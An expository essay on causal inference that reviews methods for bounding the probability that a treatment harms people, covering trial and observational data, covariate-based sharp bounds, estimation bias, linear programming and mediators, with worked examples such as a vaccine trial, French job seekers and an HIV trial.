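Many new drugs reach the market with only trial data, because nobody could choose to take them before. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, ask how much a decision-maker with only trial data should expect to gain from an observational study. The expected gain depends on the two recovery rates in the trial. For the lower limit, they assume that the overall recovery rate among people who choose for themselves is equally likely to take any value compatible with the trial. For the upper limit, they make the same assumption about the sum P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0).

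Their formulas are for the probability of benefit. The probability of harm differs from it only by the average treatment effect, which the trial determines, so the limits on harm move by the same amounts. In the running example, the overall recovery rate among people who choose their own treatment could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. The lower limit on harm rises if this rate is below 50% or above 80%, and the average rise is 0.2²/0.7, or 5.7 percentage points. The upper limit should fall by the same amount on average.

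The expected gain is greatest when both recovery rates are 50%. The formulas then predict that each limit will move by 25 points, but the trial's interval is only 50 points wide, so the two movements together would reduce it to a single point. Li and Pearl's two assumptions can both hold only if every possible dataset gives an exact answer. Many would not, because uninformative choices leave the interval unchanged. The two predictions are therefore more useful separately than added together.

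In one example, Li and Pearl simulate a vaccine trial with 1,500 people in each arm. Of those vaccinated, 53% escape infection, compared with 48% of those not vaccinated. From the trial alone, the vaccine could prevent infection in 5% to 52% of the population. Using their formulas, Li and Pearl predict that observational data would raise the lower limit by 22 points and reduce the upper one by 23. In their simulated observational study, 660 of 1,500 people choose the vaccine and 210 of them escape infection, compared with 90 of the other 840. Adding these data narrows the range to between 33% and 41%, and Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective.

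Subtracting the average effect of 5 points puts the probability of harm between 28% and 36%, which would mean that the vaccine causes infection in more than a quarter of the population. People would also have to be extraordinarily bad at choosing. Only 32% of those who took the vaccine escaped infection, but by subtraction 95% of them would have escaped without it. Of those who declined it, 11% escaped, but by subtraction 70% would have escaped if vaccinated. A much simpler explanation is that the virus was more common during the observational study than during the trial. In that case, the two sets of figures cannot be combined, and neither the high benefit nor the high harm follows from them.

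Li and Pearl's other example is a car dealer who wants to know whether a discount on hybrid cars wins any customers. In the dealer's experiment, 10% of customers buy with the discount and 90% without it, so the discount can win at most 10% of customers and may win none. Observational data are expected to raise the lower limit by only one percentage point, so Li and Pearl advise the dealer not to bother with them. By their formula, the data are also expected to lower the upper limit by 5 points, which is half of the interval, so the advice would be different for someone interested in the upper limit.

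### What the two sources must have in common

The subtraction works only if the trial and the observational data describe the same people in the same circumstances. Sarvet and Stensrud set out the assumptions formally. Apart from proper randomisation within the trial, they amount to four requirements:

- Among people with the same recorded characteristics, taking part in the trial has nothing to do with a person's potential outcomes or with the treatment they would choose.
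- Outside the trial, people receive the treatment they intend to have.
- A treatment has the same results whether a person chose it or a researcher assigned it.
- The people whom the agent will treat resemble those in the data, including in how they choose.

Volunteers for trials often fail to meet the requirement about participation. Someone who is sure which treatment they want has a good reason to avoid randomization. If such people also tend to know what suits them, the trial will contain too few of the people whose choices are most informative. For Dawid and colleagues, the condition is that the people in the observational data must resemble Ann in how the decision to take aspirin depends on what would happen with and without it. A change in price, publicity or medical advice could break this resemblance even if the drug and the disease stayed the same.

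Treatments with the same name can differ between the two sources. A trial may compare a drug with a placebo, for example, whereas people who decline the drug outside the trial may take something else. Mueller tests the method on Project STAR, a trial of small classes in Tennessee schools, using schools outside the project as observational data. For these schools, Mueller raises the upper limit for a small class from 17 pupils to 20, but a class of 19 might not have the same effect on mathematics scores as a class of 15. The "choice" in such data is also whatever process normally decides the size of a pupil's class, and it may reveal little about how that pupil would respond.

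Tian and Pearl's equations include a check on whether the trial and the observational data could describe the same population. The share of people who choose the action and recover cannot exceed the share who would recover if everyone took it, and the share who choose it and do not recover cannot exceed the share who would not recover if everyone took it. The same limits apply to the default. In the running example, 50% of people recover when everyone gets the default. If 60% of people chose the default and 90% of them recovered, the people who chose it and recovered would make up 54% of the population, so the data would fail the check. Some data, such as the vaccine figures, pass the check but still should not be combined.

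A modest mismatch between the trial and the observational data can produce a very different range for harm. Suppose care outside the trial is better, so 60% of the people in dataset B would recover under the default and 90% under the action, compared with 50% and 80% in the trial. The correct range for harm would then be 0 to 10%. An agent that used the trial's figures would get 10% to 20%, and might withhold an action that harms nobody. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* expresses doubt that real trial and observational data often meet the conditions for combining them.

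Researchers often trust the difference between a trial's two arms more than the recovery rate in either arm, because participants may be sicker or healthier than other patients. Mueller works out the bounds on harm when the trial supplies only the average treatment effect. The new upper limits still hold, since one uses only that effect and the other uses no trial data. The new lower limits can't be computed, because they compare the recovery rate in one arm with the rate outside the trial. With only the effect of 30 points, harm would still be exactly zero in dataset A, but could be anywhere from 0 to 30% in dataset B and 0 to 20% in dataset C. The evidence in B and C that the action harms anyone therefore depends on the recovery rates themselves being comparable inside and outside the trial.

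## How far do patient characteristics narrow the bounds, and how are the bounds estimated?

Besides treatment and recovery, a trial usually records what patients were like before treatment, such as their age, test results and medical history. These characteristics can also narrow the range of possible harm. Because they come from the trial itself, an agent can use them without assuming that the trial and outside records describe the same population.

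Suppose that half of the patients in the running example are younger and half are older, with these recovery rates:

| | Default | Action | Highest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Younger patients** | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| **Older patients** | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| **Everyone** | 50% | 80% | 5% |

The overall recovery rates are still 50% under the default and 80% under the action, so without knowing the patients' ages, we could conclude only that the action harms at most 20% of them. But the action cannot harm any younger patient, since all of them recover under it, and it can harm at most 10% of older patients, since only 10% recover under the default. Averaging these two limits shows that the action harms at most 5% of patients overall. An agent that had to treat everyone alike could now be sure of preferring the action at any λ below 6, instead of only below 1.5.

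### Why dividing patients never widens the range

For any set of patients, the upper bound on harm is the share who recover under the default or the share who fail to recover under the action, whichever is smaller. Without the ages, an agent averages each share over all patients (50% and 20%) and takes the smaller. With the ages, it takes the smaller share in each group and then averages across groups. A group's smaller share is no larger than either of its two shares, so this average cannot exceed 20%. By the same reasoning, dividing patients into groups can raise the lower bound but never reduce it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* gives a short proof that also covers the Makarov bounds for continuous outcomes.

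Dividing patients by the treatment they would choose, as in the previous section, is a special case, and the same conditions decide whether the range narrows. The upper bound falls in the example because the limit is set by the share who fail under the action among younger patients, but by the share who recover under the default among older patients. A characteristic can predict recovery well without narrowing the range. If the recovery rate rose from 60% to 85% among women and from 40% to 75% among men, the upper limits would be 15% and 25%, which average 20%, the same as before.

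### When patient characteristics determine the harm

Within each group, as in a whole trial, the gap between the bounds is the smallest of the recovery and failure rates under the two actions. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that the data determine the probability of harm only if this gap is zero in every group. This result extends Dawid and Senn's condition from intended choices to any recorded characteristics. In the example, the gap is zero for younger patients, because they all recover under the action, but not for older patients.

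A trial may not reveal the exact harm in a group even when one of the four response types is missing from it. Suppose the action harms no older patients, so the harmed type is missing. The trial would still show recovery rates of 10% and 60%, which are equally compatible with harm to 10% of them. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, work out when the true harm equals one of the bounds. It equals the lower bound if the action harms nobody or helps nobody in the group, and the upper bound if nobody recovers either way or nobody fails either way. An agent that knew from another source which type was missing could therefore calculate the harm exactly. Monotonicity supplies this kind of knowledge by assumption.

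The gap between the bounds also depends on how well patient characteristics predict recovery. If a doctor could tell from the records, with 90% accuracy, who would recover without treatment, the bounds would be at most 10 percentage points apart. The same is true for predicting recovery with treatment, so the more accurate of the two predictions sets the limit. Characteristics that predict neither outcome well leave a wide range, no matter how many the trial measures.

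### Kallus's bounds

Kallus, who works at Cornell University and Netflix, calls the probability of harm the fraction negatively affected. Let X stand for a patient's recorded characteristics, and let μ₀(X) and μ₁(X) be the recovery rates of such patients under the default and the action. Kallus's sharp bounds are

E[max{0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X)}] ≤ P(Y0=1, Y1=0) ≤ E[min{μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X)}],

where E is the average over all patients. This applies the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds to each kind of patient, a step that Wu, Ding and colleagues trace to work by Zhang and others in 2013. The formula also holds outside trials if X includes everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

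To show that the bounds are sharp, Kallus constructs a population that reaches each of them. For every kind of patient, he fills in the four response types so that harm is as low (or as high) as the recovery rates permit. Together these tables describe a possible population, and it would produce exactly the observed data. Mixing the two extreme populations in different proportions gives every value in between. (The printed proof swaps minimum and maximum in the lower-bound part, which would make the probability of harm in the running example −0.3. Swapping them back repairs it.)

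The lower bound measures how much the action reduces recovery among the kinds of patients who do worse with it on average. An agent that knows the same characteristics would normally give each kind of patient the action with the higher recovery rate. The lower bound on the harm from its choices is then always zero, so the data can never prove that those choices harm anyone. Wu, Ding and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of the bounds.

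### Why the obvious estimate goes wrong

The formula uses the recovery rate for each kind of patient, which a real trial can only estimate. The obvious method, called a plug-in estimate, is to fit a statistical model of recovery and put its predictions into the formula. The minimum and maximum in the formula then turn random errors in the predictions into a systematic error.

Suppose a trial divides 2,000 patients into 20 groups, with 50 patients in each arm of every group. In every group, the true recovery rate is 50% under both the action and the default, so harm could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. By chance, the action will look worse than the default in about half of the groups. The lower-bound formula counts those differences but replaces the differences in the other direction with zero, so they don't cancel out. On average, the estimated range is 4% to 46%. The standard error of the lower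 figure is only about 1.3 points, so it looks like solid evidence that the action harms people. If the same trial were divided into 200 groups of ten patients, the estimated range would be about 12% to 38%. Using finer groups can only tighten the true bounds, but it also makes the estimated bounds tighter than they should be.

Fitted models can also make the estimated upper bound too high. Many machine-learning methods pull predictions towards the average, so they understate the chance of recovery for patients who are almost certain to recover.

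### Kallus's estimator

Kallus avoids most of this by using different patients for the two parts of the calculation, a technique called cross-fitting. For the upper bound, the procedure is:

1. Divide the patients into several parts at random. For each part, fit the models on the patients in all the other parts.
2. For each patient in the part, use the models to decide which share is smaller among such patients, those who recover under the default or those who fail under the action.
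3. Estimate that share with the model's prediction. If the patient actually received the action concerned, correct the prediction by adding its error, divided by the probability of receiving that action.
4. Average the results over all patients, and calculate the standard error from their spread.

In the trial with no average effect, the action would still appear by chance to do worse in some groups within one set of patients. Other patients in those groups would show no such tendency, so the lower bound estimated from them would be zero on average.

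The correction in step 3 protects against errors in the outcome models. In a randomised trial, the probability of receiving each action is known, so the corrections cancel the average error of the predictions even if the outcome models are badly wrong. Outside trials, the researcher must estimate that probability with a treatment model, and the average error still cancels if either the treatment model or the outcome models are right. Statisticians call this property double robustness.

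Kallus also describes a property he calls double validity, which concerns mistakes in step 2. A wrong choice replaces the smaller share with the larger one, so the estimated upper bound converges to a figure that is too high but never too low. If the models chose wrongly for older patients in the example, the method would use their failure rate under the action, 40%, instead of 10%. The upper bound would then be 20% instead of 5%, which is still valid but no tighter than the bound that ignores age. Wrong choices also push the lower bound down, so someone who finds a lower bound clearly above zero can conclude that the action harms people without trusting the models.

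The confidence intervals require somewhat stronger assumptions. The models may learn slowly, but roughly speaking, their errors should fall by more than half when the number of patients grows 16-fold. A margin condition limits how many patients can be close to a tie between the two shares. A wrong choice near a tie causes little error, but these small errors add up if many patients are near one. *Path-specific harm decomposition* also assumes there are no exact ties, which excludes cases such as a whole group in which the action has no effect.

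Econometricians have studied the same problem in more general settings. *Intersection Bounds* (2009) offers half-median-unbiased estimators, meaning that the estimated bound is no tighter than the true bound at least half of the time. *Debiased Machine Learning of Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Other Causal Parameters* (Semenova, 2023) covers bounds that average minima or maxima across different kinds of people, as Kallus's bounds do. *Adaptive Estimation of Aggregated Values of Conditional Linear Programs* (2026) discusses alternatives that remain valid when the margin condition fails.

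### French job seekers

In a simulation with seven characteristics, Kallus varied how well they predict the outcome. When the characteristics predict nothing, the sharp bounds are 0% and 50%, and both approach 25% as prediction becomes perfect.

Real characteristics were much less informative. Kallus used data from a large French experiment by Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they had a job within six months. Moving from private to public counselling slightly increased employment on average, so a government might make the change to save money.

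The lower bound on harm from this change was zero without the job seekers' characteristics, but adding them raised both the bound and the lower end of its confidence interval above zero. The same happened for a move from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Kallus concludes that each change must prevent some people from finding a job they would otherwise have found, which the trial's averages alone could not show. However, the ranges narrowed only modestly, and he describes the characteristics as "somewhat uninformative".

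The method cannot say which individuals lose out. Kallus suggests starting with the kinds of people for whom the change does worse on average.

### A confidence interval is not a bound

The range of 0 to 5% for the younger and older patients assumes that the trial measured every recovery rate exactly. With 1,000 patients, split equally between the age groups and the arms, a 95% margin of error would extend the upper limit to about 7%. With 100,000 patients, the upper limit would be about 5.2%.

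A confidence interval can also be meant to contain both bounds or to contain the true probability of harm. *Path-specific harm decomposition* reports a simulation that shows the difference, with 5,000 people, one recorded characteristic and a continuous outcome. The true harm is 22%, and the sharp bounds are 8.2% and 33.3%. Over 300 simulated datasets, the plug-in method gave an average range of 10.4% to 47.5%, while a debiased method similar to Kallus's gave 6.9% to 36.1%. Yan and colleagues then extended each estimated range by 1.96 standard errors at both ends. The plug-in intervals contained both true bounds in only 7% of datasets, and the debiased intervals did so in all of them. Yet every interval from either method contained the true harm, which is well inside the bounds, so checking only for the true harm would not have revealed the error in the plug-in method.

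### Four groups are enough

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) gives a simpler way to use patient characteristics in a randomised trial. For each kind of patient, an agent needs to know only whether they do better under the action or the default, for the lower bound, and whether recoveries under the default are rarer than failures under the action, for the upper bound. The answers divide patients into at most four groups, which give the same sharp bounds as treating every combination of characteristics separately.

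Liang and Wu find the groups with a machine-learning classifier. They train it on half the patients to predict recovery under each action, and use its predictions to sort the other half into the four groups. They then count recoveries in each arm of each group, apply the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds and average over the groups. Finally, they swap the halves and average the two results. The predictions affect only which group a patient enters. Poor predictions will make the groups uninformative, but the recovery rates within each group will still be valid because of randomisation.

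Liang and Wu's method can be less affected by some mistakes than Kallus's. Suppose the models give the wrong answer for both younger and older patients in the example. Kallus's estimator would average 90% and 40% to get an upper bound of 65%. Liang and Wu's classifier would mislabel the two groups but still separate them, and counting recoveries in each would give the correct bound of 5%.

But they take minima and maxima of estimated rates in each group, which brings back the error from the trial with no average effect. This error is much smaller with four large groups than with 200 small ones. Liang and Wu prove that the estimated range is, on average, no wider than the true range for the chosen groups. They present this as a guarantee that estimation loses no information, but it also means that the estimated range tends to be too narrow.

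They tested the method on 1,000 simulated trials of 500 patients, with recovery rates of 20% under the default and 40% under the action. In one scenario the action harms almost nobody, and in the other it harms nearly a fifth of patients. The table shows the average estimated range and, in brackets, how often the range contained the true harm:

| | True harm 0.1% | True harm 19.7% |
|---|---|---|
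| **No characteristics** | 0–20.5% (100%) | 0–20.6% (62%) |
| **Nearest neighbours, plug-in** | 2.5–11.7% (0%) | 3.0–12.4% (0.1%) |
| **Nearest neighbours, four groups** | 0.1–15.2% (77%) | 7.3–20.4% (62%) |
| **Random forest, plug-in** | 0.8–15.2% (0.5%) | 7.6–20.5% (64%) |
| **Random forest, four groups** | 0.1–5.3% (77%) | 16.7–20.4% (50%) |
| **Ideal groups** | 0–0.6% (74%) | 19.2–19.8% (11%) |

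With a random forest, a standard classifier, using four groups gave much narrower ranges than plugging in the forest's predictions. In the left-hand column, those ranges were also far more likely to contain the true value. Liang and Wu compare their method only with plug-in estimates, so the simulation doesn't show whether it does better than Kallus's method.

The bottom right cell shows why estimated bounds need a margin of error. Even with the ideal groups, the range contained the true harm in only 11% of trials, because it was less than a point wide and the sampling error was larger. Liang and Wu therefore extend the range at both ends. Their extended intervals have a nominal confidence level of 75% but contained the true harm about 98% of the time.

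### A trial of HIV treatment

Liang and Wu then applied the method to ACTG 175, a randomised trial of HIV treatments. They compared zidovudine plus zalcitabine with zidovudine alone, and counted a patient as a success if their CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that HIV destroys, had increased after about 20 weeks. The combination raised the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. Without patient characteristics, the bounds showed that it could have harmed between 0 and 43.6% of patients. Using patient characteristics in a random forest narrowed the range to between 0.4% and 31.8%, and five other classifiers gave upper bounds between 33% and 36%.

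The extended interval for the random forest ran from 0 to 35.3%. Liang and Wu conclude that there is no evidence of harm, but an interval this wide is not much evidence of safety either. An agent that treated the estimated bounds as exact could be sure of preferring the combination only if λ were below about 0.37, compared with 0.27 without the patient characteristics. *Is the treatment beneficial?* (2026), which studies outcomes on an ordered scale, similarly finds that adjusted bounds are often too wide to show clearly whether a treatment helps.

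### Estimators that assume more

Earlier researchers often made assumptions about the joint distribution so that they could estimate a single number instead of a range. Some assumed monotonicity or ruled out other response types. Others assumed that the two outcomes are independent among patients with the same characteristics, or among those who also share the same value of some hidden variable. Liang and Wu reject these methods because no trial can test their assumptions.

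When patient characteristics narrow the bounds, the choice between assuming monotonicity and assuming independence matters less. For the younger and older patients, the estimated harm is zero under monotonicity and 2% under independence within each age group. The bounds are 0 and 5%, so the independence estimate can be wrong by at most 3 percentage points. Without the ages, the independence estimate would be 10% and could be wrong by 10 points in either direction.

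Wu, Ding and colleagues take a middle course by assuming a range for the correlation ρ between a patient's two outcomes, given their characteristics. Harm among patients of one kind is then

μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ√[μ₀(1 − μ₀)μ₁(1 − μ₁)].

In the running example without ages, the probability of harm is 0.1 − 0.2ρ, and the recovery rates limit ρ to between −0.5 and 0.5. If ρ is not negative, the probability of harm is at most 10%. If ρ is at most 0.2, it is at least 6%, even though the action does better on average.

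They regard a positive correlation as a mild assumption in medicine, because a patient's unmeasured health affects both outcomes. This argument weakens as the trial records more about patients' health, since ρ measures only the dependence that remains among patients with the same records. For a drug like treatment 2, to which some patients have an unrecorded allergy, ρ could easily be zero or less. Liang and Wu object that it is hard to choose any range for ρ without good background knowledge.

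Sampling error is also a problem for methods that give a single number. In a study of voter mailings, Shahn and Madigan estimated that 100% of people who would have voted without a mailing still voted after getting one, as did 5.4% of those who would otherwise have stayed at home. The estimated harm was therefore zero. Because 100% is the highest value a probability can take, this estimate invalidated both the normal approximation and the bootstrap confidence intervals they had planned to use. They reported the estimate of zero harm without a margin of error.

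## What can partial causal knowledge add, and what happens with more than two actions or outcomes?

Besides patient characteristics, an agent may have other information that can narrow the range of possible harm. For example, it may know that a drug works only by lowering blood pressure, or have results from a trial of a related treatment. Deriving a new formula for every such combination would be slow. Instead, a computer can use linear programming to find the smallest and largest amounts of harm that fit everything the agent knows. Balke and Pearl applied this method to counterfactuals in the 1990s, and Tian and Pearl used it for their bounds.

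### The program for one action and one default

Let R be the share of people who recover either way, H the share harmed, G the share helped (those who gain) and N the share who never recover. A subscript of 1 marks people who would choose the action if left to themselves, and 0 marks those who would choose the default, which makes eight unknowns. In the earlier dataset B, half of people choose the action and all of them recover, as do 80% of the rest. Together with the running trial, dataset B gives these constraints:

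| What the data show | Constraint |
|---|---|
| **Recovery under the default (trial)** | R₀ + R₁ + H₀ + H₁ = 50% |
| **Recovery under the action (trial)** | R₀ + R₁ + G₀ + G₁ = 80% |
| **Chose the default and recovered** | R₀ + H₀ = 40% |
| **Chose the default and did not recover** | G₀ + N₀ = 10% |
| **Chose the action and recovered** | R₁ + G₁ = 50% |
| **Chose the action and did not recover** | H₁ + N₁ = 0% |

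No share can be negative. The program minimises and then maximises H₀ + H₁ subject to these constraints. The bottom row makes H₁ and N₁ zero, and the other rows reduce to H₀ = 10% + G₀, where G₀ can be anything from 0 to 10%. Harm is therefore between 10% and 20%, the same range the Tian–Pearl formulas gave.

*Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) uses the same eight unknowns and explains how to add further knowledge. Assuming monotonicity, for instance, sets H₀ and H₁ to zero. With dataset B this leaves no solution, so the solver reports that the program is infeasible. The method can therefore detect when data rule out monotonicity, without a separate test.

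Weaker assumptions can also be used. Suppose the agent assumes that people's outcomes under the action and the default are not negatively correlated. Given the trial's recovery rates, R₀ + R₁ must then be at least 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, which limits harm to at most 10%. With dataset B, the assumption also forces G₀ to be zero, so harm is exactly 10%.

Further studies can add constraints, but a trial of a different treatment does so only under an assumption about how its effects relate to those of the treatments being compared. Suppose the default is an old drug, the action is a new one, and another trial in the same population gave patients both drugs together. If neither drug ever undoes the effect of the other, everyone who would recover on either drug alone would also recover on the combination. That group consists of the 80% who recover on the new drug plus those who recover only on the old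 one, who are the people harmed by switching. If 85% recover on the combination, switching harms at most 5% of patients.

### Knowing how the action works

In 2022, Mueller, Li and Pearl showed how causal diagrams can tighten the Tian–Pearl bounds for binary treatments and outcomes. Some of their bounds average over groups of patients, as in the previous section. To compute these, one must know that the treatment does not affect the characteristic that defines the groups, and have the trial results for every group and the distribution of the characteristic. Their other bounds use a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome.

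Suppose the action in the running example works only by lowering blood pressure. Under the default, 40% of patients have low blood pressure, and under the action all of them do. Of patients with low blood pressure, 80% recover, compared with 30% of the others. These figures give the example's recovery rates, 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50% under the default and 80% under the action. The action changes nothing for the 40% who would have had low blood pressure anyway, so it can't harm them. A fifth of that group, or 8% of all patients, fail to recover either way. In total, 20% of patients fail to recover under the action, so it could have harmed at most the remaining 12%. The upper bound on harm therefore falls from 20% to 12%, while the lower bound stays at zero.

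If the action doesn't bring everyone to the same blood pressure, the general formula also requires that nothing unmeasured affects both blood pressure and recovery. The assumption that the drug affects recovery only through blood pressure is already very strong. It rules out every side effect that bypasses blood pressure, including an allergy like the one that makes treatment 2 dangerous. An agent that needs to account for unknown side effects therefore can't use this bound.

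Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, extend these bounds to cases where the agent knows only part of the diagram or has incomplete data. For instance, one dataset might break down results by age and another by sex, with no dataset recording both. Mueller, Li and Pearl's method would use whichever characteristic gave the tighter bound. Xie and Li put both sets of constraints into one linear program, which requires a single population to be consistent with all the datasets. The treatment must not affect any of the characteristics, but the agent need not know how they are related.

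They compared the methods on 1,000 randomly generated distributions for each diagram. The table shows the average distance between the upper and lower bounds, in percentage points. They bounded the probability of benefit, but the distances for harm are the same.

| | Tian–Pearl | Mueller, Li and Pearl | Xie and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One characteristic** | 21.4 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| **Six characteristics, in separate tables** | 39.7 | 32.5 | 31.7 |
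| **A confounder and a mediator** | 28.3 | 24.2 | 23.1 |

Most of the gain comes from using any characteristic at all. With six characteristics, combining the tables removes less than one further point. Adding the mediator removes about one point on average and narrows the range in only 245 of the 1,000 cases. These results give little reason to expect much from a mediator when the action also affects the outcome in other ways, though random distributions may not resemble medical data.

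### When the program stops being linear

Xie and Li's method for mediators is no longer a linear program, because it can require multiplying two unknowns. If a patient's blood pressure response to treatment is independent of how their recovery depends on blood pressure, the share of patients with a particular combination of responses is the product of two shares, and sometimes neither share is known. A solver may then stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The reported maximum would be too low, or the minimum too high, and the agent would overestimate how much it knows about harm.

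Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, works out when one linear program is enough to get sharp bounds from observational data and a complete diagram. The result covers diagrams in which each set of variables connected by unmeasured causes has at most two such causes. One can check three conditions by looking at the diagram and the question:

- The parts of the diagram that the question doesn't involve can be left out without losing any restriction on the data.
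- In the remaining parts, the unmeasured causes impose only linear constraints.
- The question does not require multiplying unknowns from separate parts.

Questions about harm often fail the last condition even when questions about average effects meet it. In one of Bellot's examples, a treatment affects a mediator, which affects the outcome, and an unmeasured cause influences both the treatment and the mediator. A linear program bounds the average effect between −8 and 12 percentage points. But the probability that someone would recover with the treatment but not without it depends on both how the mediator responds to the treatment in that person and how the outcome responds to the mediator, so the program for bounding it multiplies two unknown distributions.

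Weaker causal assumptions can make the problem easier to solve. In another example, a second unmeasured cause influences the mediator and the outcome, so their responses are no longer independent and the program no longer has to multiply their probabilities. The diagram still implies one independence, but that constraint is linear because it involves the distribution of the treatment, which is known from the data. For Bellot's invented data, the probability of recovering only with the treatment is between 0 and 60%. Allowing a single unmeasured cause to influence all three variables widens this to 0 to 65%. Assuming instead that the treatment never lowers the mediator narrows it to 0 to 45%, and keeps the program linear because it only sets some unknowns to zero.

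An agent facing a nonlinear program can therefore drop an independence assumption and solve a linear program instead. The resulting range is still valid but can be much wider. In the average-effect example, allowing one unmeasured cause to influence all three variables widens the range to between −48 and 52 points.

### More than two actions or outcomes

With m actions, including the default, and n possible outcomes, there are nᵐ response types. Recording which action each person would choose multiplies the number of unknowns by m. With two outcomes, adding a third action raises the number of unknowns from 8 to 24. Five actions and five outcomes give 15,625 unknowns, and ten of each give 100 billion.

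An agent with only trial data can avoid most of this growth, since it needs only the arms for the action and the default. Observational data are harder to use. With two actions, subtraction gives the recovery rate under the default among people who choose the action, but with three it gives only a total for everyone who doesn't choose the default, and we can't tell how to divide that total between the people who choose each of the other two actions.

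Shu, Wang and Li published formulas in 2026 for bounds that deal with this problem for any number of actions and outcomes. They proved that the bounds were valid, but could check their sharpness only numerically, for variables with three or four values. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) then proves that the bounds are sharp in every case.

For harm, we need the share of people who would have one outcome, i, under the default and a worse one, j, under the action. Let α₀ be the share who get i under the default in a trial, and α₁ the share who get j under the action. In the observational data, let c₀ and c₁ be the shares who choose the default and the action. Let β₀ be the share who choose the default and get i, and β₁ the share who choose the action and get j. The share we want is at least the largest of

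- 0
- α₀ + α₁ − 1
- β₀ + α₁ + c₁ − β₁ − 1
- β₁ + α₀ + c₀ − β₀ − 1

and at most the smallest of

- α₀
- α₁
- (α₀ − β₀) + (α₁ − β₁)
- β₀ + β₁ + (1 − c₀ − c₁).

With two actions and a binary outcome, these are the Tian–Pearl bounds. The bracketed term at the end is the share of people who choose some other action, and it can widen bounds that observational data had narrowed. Suppose we add a third treatment to dataset A, where the bounds had put harm at exactly zero. Now 50% of people choose the action and all recover, 30% choose the default and none recover, and 20% choose the third treatment. The data don't rule out that everyone in this last group would recover under the default but not under the action, so harm could again be as high as 20%.

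Shu and Li prove the upper bound by grouping people by the treatment they chose and finding how many people with the required pair of outcomes each group could contain. The limits in the formula are exactly the conditions under which the groups have room for all these people. For the lower bound, they treat the potential outcomes as goods flowing through a network into groups of limited capacity. Some people must have both outcomes only if the groups lack room to assign the two outcomes to different people. The argument also reduces the size of the linear program, which needs only 20 unknowns for one pair of outcomes when there are five actions and five outcomes.

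These formulas bound one pair of outcomes at a time, but expected harm sums the probabilities of many pairs, each weighted by the utility lost. Suppose a patient can die, survive with a disability or recover, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that each outcome occurs in a third of patients in both arms of a trial. Up to a third of patients could go from recovery to disability, and the same limit applies to going from disability to death and from recovery to death. Adding these bounds with their weights gives 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. But these groups can't all be that large in one population, and the true upper bound on expected harm is 0.67. An agent should therefore bound the weighted sum with a single linear program instead of adding separate bounds.

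Covariates and mediators can also narrow the bounds when there are more than two actions or outcomes. In *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, Shu, Lei and Li (2026) consider a hypothetical drug for preventing diabetes. They bound the share of people who would have no diabetes if they took the drug regularly, prediabetes if they took it occasionally and diabetes if they never took it. In a made-up study of 900 people, dividing people by family history lowers the upper bound from 55.1% to 3.3%. It falls this far because, in each family-history group, one of the three required outcomes occurs in only one person in 30 at the relevant level of use. In another made-up study, where the drug works only through blood glucose, measuring glucose lowers the upper bound from 50.7% to 15.1%.

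Mediators did less well in their simulations, which used 100,000 random distributions for each diagram. With three levels of treatment and outcome, a covariate reduced the average width of the range from 19.5 to 14.1 points, and a mediator that carried the whole effect of treatment reduced it from 17.8 to 11.9. If the treatment also had a direct effect, the mediator narrowed the range in only 0.04% of cases. With five levels, a mediator that carried the whole effect narrowed it in 1.3% of cases, while a covariate still did so in almost all of them. However, the simulations required a match at every level of treatment, which is much rarer than a match for the two potential outcomes that a harm-averse agent usually needs at a time.

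### Direct harm and harm through a mediator

A cancer drug might harm some patients through its toxicity and others in other ways. *Path-specific harm decomposition* separates these harms with a third potential outcome, the one a patient would have if they took the drug but their toxicity stayed at its level without the drug. Direct harm means that this third outcome is worse than the outcome without the drug. Indirect harm, which comes through the change in toxicity, means that the patient's actual outcome with the drug is worse than the third outcome.

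The shares of people harmed in these two ways don't add up to the total share harmed. Suppose half of patients would recover without the drug, fail to recover with the drug if toxicity stayed unchanged, and recover with the drug and its usual toxicity. The other half would have the opposite outcome in each case. The drug harms the first half directly and the second half indirectly, yet every patient has the same outcome with it as without it. An agent deciding whether to give this drug needs only the total, which is zero. The separate shares matter if the agent can change one of the pathways. If it prevented the change in toxicity, for example, the drug would harm half of patients and help the other half.

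No trial of the drug directly shows the outcomes patients would have if they took it without any change in toxicity. *Path-specific harm decomposition* identifies the distribution of these outcomes by assuming, among other things, that the recorded characteristics account for everything that influences both the mediator and the outcome. It then applies the Makarov bounds within each kind of patient. In a simulation where the average direct and indirect effects are both positive, 41% of people are harmed directly, and the sharp bounds are 22% and 45%. Indirect harm affects 22% of people, with much wider bounds of 18% and 80%.

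The method's application to real data uses Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered randomly chosen low-income families vouchers to move to better neighbourhoods. Earlier studies found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. With neighbourhood poverty as the mediator, *Path-specific harm decomposition* estimates that the offer worsened the mental health of at least 27% of adults through pathways other than neighbourhood poverty. The bounds on harm through neighbourhood poverty are wide.

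The 27% depends heavily on the assumption about the mediator. The experiment randomised the vouchers, but families still decided where to live, and whatever influenced that decision may also have affected their mental health. If an offer changes every family's exposure to poverty at least slightly, nobody in the experiment has the intermediate outcome. Without assumptions beyond the randomisation of vouchers, direct harm could then affect nobody or almost everybody.

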